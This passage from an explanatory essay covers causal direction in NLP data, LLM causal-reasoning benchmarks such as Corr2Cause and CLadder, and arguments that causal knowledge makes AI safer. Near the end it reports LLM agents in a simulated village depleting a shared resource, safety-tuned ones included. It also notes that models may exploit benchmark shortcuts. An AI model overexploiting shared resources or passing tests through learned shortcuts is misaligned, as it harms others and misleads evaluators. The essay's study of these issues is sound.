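In a separate line of work, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues at Google and the University of Chicago reached a related conclusion without relying on ICM. Their 2021 paper, *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, studied classifiers that rely on a feature they should ignore. It compared two forms of regularisation, each of which adds a penalty for unwanted behaviour during training. Let $f(X)$ be the classifier's prediction, $Y$ the true label and $Z$ the feature it should ignore.

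- The marginal penalty pushes the predictions to have the same distribution whatever the value of $Z$, or $f(X) \perp Z$.
- The conditional penalty asks for this only among examples with the same true label, or $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.

They proved that a classifier that truly ignores $Z$ satisfies the conditional requirement in anticausal data. In causal data it satisfies the marginal one, provided that the link between $Y$ and $Z$ comes from a confounder. To see why the choice matters, suppose a classifier must tell from a review whether the product is clothing, and most clothing reviews in the training data are hostile. Even a perfect classifier will answer "clothing" more often for hostile reviews. The marginal penalty counts this difference against it, but the conditional penalty does not, because it compares clothing reviews only with other clothing reviews.

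Veitch and colleagues ran nearly this experiment on Amazon reviews, using the star rating as a proxy for sentiment, $Z$. For an anticausal task, they predicted the product's clothing category, since the product shapes the review. For a causal task, they predicted whether readers would vote a review helpful. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the test reviews and measured how much the predictions changed. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure made the classifier more stable, while the marginal penalty made the clothing classifier less stable. The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed.

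They found the same thing in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which annotators received a label such as "contradiction" and wrote a sentence to fit it. Classifiers learn to treat words like "not" as a sign of contradiction. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the group of examples where the classifier did worst, but the marginal penalty did not improve it.

This is better evidence than the meta-analysis that causal direction matters for training. The data, model and metric stay the same and only the penalty changes, so differences between tasks cannot explain the result. However, the method requires measurements of $Z$, and causal direction alone does not always determine which penalty to use. If the link between $Y$ and $Z$ in causal data comes from how people selected the examples, the conditional penalty can be the right one. Veitch and colleagues add that it is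 not obvious how to extend the method to tasks such as question answering.

### Does the review cause the rating?

In 2021, Jin and colleagues classified review sentiment as anticausal. In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (2024), Lyu, Jin and colleagues instead tried to sort individual reviews by whether the customer decided on the rating before or after writing the review.

To tell the two apart, they used the peak-end rule from psychology, the idea that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. A sentiment model scored every sentence from 1 to 5. They counted a review as review-first if its star rating was closer to the average score of all its sentences, and as rating-first if it was closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one. By this measure, 56% of the Yelp reviews, 54% of the Amazon reviews and 39% of the app reviews were review-first.

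One of their own examples shows how fragile the method is. A four-star review of a casino bar has sentence scores of 4.57, 4.67, 4.53, 4.20 and 1.60. The overall average is 3.91 and the average of the peak and end is 3.14. The overall average is closer to 4, so the review counts as review-first. But the sentence that scored 1.60 is a friendly tip to order two dipping sauces. If the model had scored it as a neutral 3, the averages would have been 4.19 and 3.84, and the review would have been classified the other way because the peak-end average would have been closer to 4.

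A more serious problem is that nobody has checked whether the peak-end rule, which describes memory, can show which came first, the rating or the text. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not ask the reviewers. If the method works, roughly half the reviews on Yelp and Amazon are causal data, and the meta-analysis was wrong to count such datasets as simply anticausal.

They then tested whether LLMs predict ratings better when the prompt describes the correct causal direction. One prompt described a customer who wrote the review before choosing a rating, and the other described a customer who chose the rating first. The table gives F1 scores on 1,000 Yelp reviews. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

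| Model | Review-first data, matching prompt | Review-first data, other prompt | Rating-first data, matching prompt | Rating-first data, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6.1 | 16.0 | 48.5 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 55.2 | 36.2 | 66.8 | 56.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | 52.7 | 35.1 | 71.2 | 54.7 |
| GPT-3 | 38.4 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 74.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6 | 52.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 76.8 | 72.5 |

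The matching prompt did better for three of the six models on review-first data and for five on rating-first data, with GPT-3.5 practically tied on the latter. LLaMA and Alpaca clearly benefited from matching. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, did not, since it scored about 4.3 points higher with the rating-first prompt on both kinds of review.

Lyu and colleagues emphasise the gains over a standard prompt, which reach 32 points for GPT-2 and 14 for GPT-4 on rating-first reviews. But a prompt with the wrong causal story also improved GPT-4's score by 10 points. Most of GPT-4's improvement must therefore come from something the two prompts share, perhaps that both put the model in the customer's position. When the team traced which sentences influenced LLaMA and Alpaca, neither model gave the last sentence the weight that the peak-end rule requires.

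### Newer models and the pretraining objection

More recent work on LLMs and causal direction mostly tests whether a model can identify a cause. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (2026) reports that plain prompting did no better than chance at deciding which of two artificial event sequences caused the other, even with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. A method that had the models generate sequences averaged 92% F1. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) argues that LLMs can represent causal direction internally and still get it wrong in yes-or-no answers. In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025), some models got worse at recognising causal relations when a rewritten text mentioned the effect before the cause. None of these three works tests the 2021 claim, which concerns the order in which people produced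 the data rather than the order in which a text mentions cause and effect.

LLMs raise an objection to the prediction that unlabelled text should hardly help in causal tasks. Developers pretrain them on huge amounts of unlabelled text, and this has greatly improved summarisation and parsing, which are both causal tasks. *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) gives the prediction a precise mathematical form. It shows for a class of parametric models that the excess error in a causal task shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of labelled examples, while in an anticausal task it typically shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of unlabelled examples.

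Part of the explanation is that pretraining gives a model outputs as well as inputs. Web text even contains complete pairs, such as articles followed by summaries and questions followed by answers. The semi-supervised learning (SSL) prediction covers only extra inputs, and Jin and colleagues explicitly excluded methods that use extra outputs.

This works for summarisation but much less well for parsing, because parse trees are rare in ordinary text. For parsing, the best reply is that a language's grammar is a confounder. It shapes both the sentences people write and the trees linguists draw for them, so unlabelled sentences contain some information about the right parse.

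The reply preserves the theory but weakens its prediction. Grammar and meaning affect the input and output of almost every language task, so nearly all such tasks are confounded to some degree. ICM then implies only that SSL should help less in causal tasks than in similar anticausal ones, not that it fails in causal tasks. Researchers could test this weaker claim by pretraining a model on inputs alone and comparing its gains on causal and anticausal versions of the same task.

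### Recording the direction

Jin and colleagues "strongly suggest" that people who collect NLP data record its causal direction. Collectors can gather data in one direction only and say so, or label each pair in a mixed dataset, for example by marking which text is the translation. Developers could then mark the direction with a tag at the start of the model's input, or use self-training only on anticausal data. The advice takes little effort to follow and is useful even if ICM is not exactly right, because Ni and colleagues found large differences between training directions, whatever the cause.

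Translation researchers were already taking the direction of translation into account. In *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019), Riley, Caswell and colleagues trained classifiers to detect which side of a sentence pair was the translation, then used the labels to make a system produce more natural text. According to Ni and colleagues, nearly all translation test sets record the original language, but most training data does not.

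There are few signs that people elsewhere followed the advice. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) repeats it, along with the 2021 classification of tasks. Outside NLP, an article in the journal Psychometrika uses the link between causal direction and SSL to test for reverse causation, according to Northeastern University's *Testing of Reverse Causality Using Semi-Supervised Machine Learning*. When Ecosyste.ms last checked in March 2025, the code for the 2021 paper had seven stars and three copies on GitHub and had last been updated in November 2021. It is often too late to follow the advice for older datasets. Lyu and colleagues had to use the peak-end rule because the Yelp, Amazon and app review datasets contain no record of whether the rating or the text came first.

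## Whether causal reasoning makes AI more robust and trustworthy

Labels for causal direction give developers information about a dataset. Jin has also argued more broadly that an AI system must itself understand causes to act safely.

### Jin's argument

In a 2024 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP, *Zhijing Jin on LLMs, Causality, and Multi-Agent Systems*, Jin argued that most available data are observational, but every decision is an intervention. In her view, a safe agent therefore needs to know what will happen if it does A and what will happen if it does B before a "moral module" or a reward model can judge which outcome is better.

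Filan objected that many AI researchers manage without causal terms and would instead give the agent a model of how probable each outcome is given each action. He asked what the causal framing adds. Jin again pointed to the gap between observational data and decisions. Voters choosing a president, for instance, have never seen the world in which the other candidate governs.

Suppose a drug halves the death rate, from 40% to 20% among severely ill patients and from 4% to 2% among mild cases. Doctors give it mostly to the severely ill, so they make up 90% of patients who get the drug and 10% of those who don't. The overall death rate is 18.2% with the drug and 7.6% without it. An agent that learned these conditional probabilities from hospital records would withhold a drug that saves lives.

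Filan's alternative works if the agent also conditions on how ill each patient was, or if it learns from trials that assigned the drug at random. So ordinary probabilities can be enough, but choosing which ones to use takes causal knowledge.

Jin's other proposal was to use causal methods to find out what inside a model produces its behaviour. Filan wondered how this could work, since causal inference seems to rely on randomness and a trained network can be deterministic. Jin answered that researchers can intervene on a network directly. Neuroscientists mostly have to watch which parts of a brain are active, or study patients with brain damage. With an LLM, researchers can:

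- set a neuron to a chosen value and see how the output changes
- switch parts of the network between two states to find which part carries an effect (mediation analysis)
- match groups of neurons to the steps of a simpler computation (causal abstraction)

This proposal doesn't depend on the first one. Researchers can use interventions to study a model that knows nothing about causes.

### Trade-offs between fairness, accuracy and other goals

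*Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on which Jin is the third of six authors, extends the argument. It starts from the observation that the goals of trustworthy AI often conflict. A lender that removes every feature correlated with race from its model loses some accuracy, and a hospital that adds noise to its records to protect privacy makes them less useful.

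They argue that a causal graph can reduce such conflicts because it lets developers block some paths and keep others. Their example is COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, which was more likely to classify Black defendants as high-risk. Using a causal model, developers might find that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods distorts the records. Adjusting for the policing could make the predictions fairer and more accurate, whereas ignoring race would leave the distortion in place. This is only a suggestion about what an analysis might find, and it depends on knowing how policing affected the data.

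The same six researchers developed the idea in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (2026). They describe each goal as a requirement that a model's behaviour stay the same under some change. Fairness requires this when a protected attribute such as age changes, robustness when the environment changes, and privacy when one person's data is removed. Conflicts arise when developers impose these requirements on every correlation at once.

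To illustrate this, they simulated a system that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects the outcome through laboratory results, which the model is allowed to use, and through type of insurance, which they treat as an unfair proxy for age. Each hospital also leaves its own artefacts in the data. Adding noise to all features, or penalising any dependence on age, improved some measures but worsened others. A model that used the causal graph to drop the unfair and non-causal variables performed best on fairness, privacy and explainability.

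Much of that result follows from the set-up. The fairness score measures how much predictions depend on insurance type, and the causal model does not take insurance type as an input. The explainability score is the share of the predictions' variance that comes from causally justified features, and the causal model uses only those features. A method with only partial causal knowledge and training data from many hospitals was more robust than the causal model in an unseen hospital. Binkyte and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and leave open how far it generalises.

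They also change how accuracy is defined. If insurance type helps predict readmission in the available data, dropping it lowers accuracy in the ordinary sense. They prefer "interventional accuracy", meaning accuracy after the relevant changes have happened. That is a sensible measure for a model that will face such changes, but part of the conflict disappears only because the definition has changed. They accept that some conflicts will remain, since people can agree on a causal effect and still disagree about whether it is fair to use it. A wrong causal graph can also make a model ignore information it should use.

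### Does causal knowledge make a model robust?

Binkyte and colleagues support the link between causality and robustness with a theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), which shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that keeps choosing well across a wide enough range of shifts in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Intuitively, an agent that was wrong about what affects what would eventually meet a change that led it to choose badly.

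Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared predictors that used only causal features with predictors that used all available features. The causal predictors did not generalise better to new domains, which seems to be evidence against the view that causal reasoning makes AI more robust.

The two results are compatible. The theorem shows that robustness implies causal knowledge, but it doesn't follow that restricting a model to causal features will make it robust. The theorem also concerns a very wide range of shifts, while two real domains may differ only a little. Most importantly, a model can know the causal structure and still use features that aren't causes.

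Suppose one model predicts a disease from risk factors, which are causes, and is right 70% of the time in any hospital. A second model also uses symptoms, and is right 90% of the time in its own hospital and 80% in another, where staff record symptoms less carefully. The second model's accuracy drops between hospitals but is still higher than the first's in both. Then suppose a new medicine suppresses the symptoms without curing the disease, and the second model's accuracy falls to 50%. The first model is more accurate only after this larger change. An agent that understood the causal structure would do better overall than either model, because it would use the symptoms in the first two cases and discount them in the third.

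Developers therefore can't expect a rule such as "use only causes" to make a model robust, and the rule may reduce accuracy when shifts are modest. The 2021 prediction about domain adaptation is separate, because it compared causal and anticausal tasks rather than features within a task.

The theorem also allows for an alternative to Jin's programme. If robust agents must learn causal models anyway, developers might get causal models simply by training larger systems on more varied data. Binkyte and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that this outcome is "neither guaranteed nor controllable". Tests of causal reasoning can help show whether it is already happening.

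### Early tests of LLMs

Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2023) tested models by intervening on their input. They changed arithmetic word problems and measured how the answers responded to irrelevant wording and to the numbers that matter. The answer should stay the same when a problem about Anna's apples becomes one about Omar's pears, but it should change when three apples become five. A model is fragile if its answer changes in the first case, and it isn't doing the sum if its answer fails to change correctly in the second.

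*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests formal causal reasoning. Its dataset, Corr2Cause, has 207,972 items, each of which lists the correlations among two to six variables and proposes a causal relation between two of them. The model has to decide whether the relation must hold. Because the variables have names like A and B, remembered facts about the world don't help.

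In one item of this type, three variables, A, B and C, form a closed system with no hidden causes. A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. The question is whether A directly causes C.

1. A and B are independent, so no arrow joins them. The remaining links are A–C and B–C.
2. These links can point in four ways: A → C → B, A ← C ← B, A ← C → B or A → C ← B.
3. In the first three, A and B would be correlated, because one affects the other through C or because C affects both.
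4. Only A → C ← B is left, so A must directly cause C and the claim is valid.

If A and B were correlated, and independent only given C, the first three graphs would all fit. A causes C in just one of them, so the claim would be invalid. The procedure assumes that two effects never happen to cancel out and create an independence that the graph doesn't imply.

The 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested did badly. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29.1, and the best score, 33.4, came from BART MNLI, an older and much smaller model. Random guessing scores 20.4, and calling every claim valid, as one version of GPT-3 did, scores 26.4. The second is the better baseline, and GPT-4 beat it by only 2.7 points.

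Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised the score of the best model, RoBERTa-Large MNLI, to 94.7. The score dropped to 55.5 when Jin and colleagues reworded the proposed relations without changing their meaning, and to 67.9 when they instead renamed the variables from the other end of the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. The model had evidently learned the phrasing of the training items along with whatever it learned about causes.

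### Newer models on Corr2Cause

Those results are for models from 2023 and earlier. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.6, more than twice GPT-4's result. Splitting the task into four prompts, one for each stage of a standard causal discovery algorithm, raised the scores to 83.8 and 79.8.

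Even the single prompt explained the algorithm, so the models didn't have to find the method. The improvement over GPT-4 therefore reflects both better models and more help. The experiment still shows that LLMs can carry out a causal procedure fairly reliably when given instructions, which may be all a scientist needs from them.

There is also some evidence that causal reasoning skill carries over between tests. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, trained small models on 66,603 causal problems of their own. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, improved from 32.3 to 47.7 on Corr2Cause, although the training problems came from a different generator. This is more encouraging than a high score after fine-tuning on Corr2Cause itself, but 47.7 is still far from mastery.

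### CLadder and the problem of shortcuts

Jin and other colleagues released a second test, CLadder, in 2023. It has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions that a program generates from causal graphs and probabilities, most of them set in a short story. The questions cover associations, interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened if something had been different). *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used the same program to generate 9,866 questions, on which random guessing would score about 50%.

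| Model | Accuracy without extended reasoning | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | – |

The last row is the worrying one because a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, beat every LLM that answered without extended reasoning. The classifier has no representation of causal graphs. Clarke and colleagues trained it on CLadder questions using only surface features, such as the question's length, a few of its numbers and whether it contains words like "increase".

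It can do this because the generator leaves patterns in the questions. When a question asks whether an intervention raises the chance of an outcome, comparing the first two probabilities in the text nearly always gives the right answer. That kind of comparison gives the wrong answer in the example of ice cream and shark attacks. For questions about collider bias (a false link that appears when we select cases by a common effect), the answer depends only on whether the question says "affect" or "not affect".

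CLadder has been public since 2023, so newer LLMs may have learned these patterns in training. Clarke and colleagues looked for signs of this by deleting parts of the questions. When they removed the background conditions and the causal graph, five leading models' accuracy fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

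They conclude that shortcuts are the most likely explanation for the high scores. The last result is hard to reconcile with sound reasoning, but some of the others are weaker evidence. Without the probabilities, a model can still guess from common knowledge, for example that smoking raises the risk of cancer, so a score above 50% doesn't necessarily mean that it learned CLadder's patterns.

Their own figures also contain evidence of real reasoning. On counterfactual questions with no element of chance, the random forest scored 48.6%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 scored 94.0% with extended reasoning and 70.1% without. Surface features are of little use on these questions, and a memorised shortcut shouldn't depend so heavily on extended reasoning.

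Clarke and colleagues also report that every commercial LLM they tried scored at chance on CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactuals. The result is doubtful because Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, scored 50.4% in their test and 68.3% in Dai and colleagues' test. The prompts or some other detail of their set-up may have lowered the models' scores. If the result is confirmed, it would be strong evidence against a general skill.

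Some of CLadder's questions may be faulty. Dai and colleagues inspected 50 and judged eight to be defective, but at least one of the questions they print as an example of a defect is sound. They say it doesn't give enough numbers to calculate the effect of "jyka" on "kwox" through "yupt". But jyka affects kwox only through yupt, so that effect is the whole effect, which is zero because kwox has a probability of 3% with or without jyka.

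### A harder test, and real research

Dai and colleagues' test set is a useful independent comparison because they controlled for one of the main shortcuts. They call an intervention question "naive" if a plain conditional probability gives the right answer, which happens when no confounding interferes. Without controls, 73.5% of their questions about average treatment effects were naive. Qwen3-8B answered 48.6% of the naive questions correctly and 17.8% of the rest. The non-naive questions also need more arithmetic, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

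GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.1% across all 18 types of question, far below the scores of larger models on CLadder. Many of the answers are numbers rather than yes or no, so guessing helps much less. The test included no model as strong as GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so its results don't show how well those models would do.

In all these tests, the question supplies the causal graph or the correlations, whereas scientists usually have to start with a dataset and a research question. Jin's group took up this problem with CauSciBench, a benchmark for end-to-end causal inference in scientific research, which Acharya and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. According to *InterveneBench* (2026), a rival benchmark for social science, CauSciBench still provides the data in advance and concentrates on calculation, leaving out the choice of assumptions beforehand and the interpretation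 afterwards.

That criticism matters for Jin's argument. In the drug example, the calculation is easy once someone has thought to record how ill the patients were, but an agent in the real world would have to think of that itself.

### Knowing the consequences and acting well

Even a perfect score on these tests would cover only the first of Jin's two steps, knowing what an action will do. An agent with bad aims needs that knowledge as much as one with good aims, since a fraudster also has to predict how victims will react. The tests also present each problem in only one setting. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder can't show whether a model's behaviour changes with the context in which people use it.

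Dai and colleagues provide the closest thing to evidence that causal training improves a model's conduct. They measured whether a model's answers are faithful to its reasoning, meaning that the two agree and that altering the reasoning affects the answer. After training on their causal problems, Qwen3-4B's faithfulness score rose from 31.2% to 94.6% on medical questions, from 75.0% to 87.1% on legal questions and from 77.0% to 92.3% on questions about tables.

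A model is easier to check when its stated reasons are the ones that produce its answer, so greater faithfulness is a real gain in trustworthiness. But the causal content of the training data may not have produced this gain. The models learned from worked answers by stronger models, and the rival training sets were causal too. Training on equally careful answers to non-causal problems would show whether causality matters here. A faithful model can still have bad aims and reason openly towards a harmful answer.

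In the AXRP interview, Jin described a case where the two steps are hard to tell apart. Her group put LLM agents in a simulated village that shared a limited resource. The agents knew the limit and how fast the resource grew back. In each round they decided how much to take, discussed the results and made plans. Many groups used up the resource early, including some made up of models that their developers had tuned for safety.

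The agents may have failed to foresee the collapse, or they may have foreseen it and taken too much anyway. Better causal reasoning would help only in the first case. Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking each agent, before it harvests, to predict how much will be left. If an agent predicts the collapse correctly and still takes too much, the fault is in its judgement or aims.
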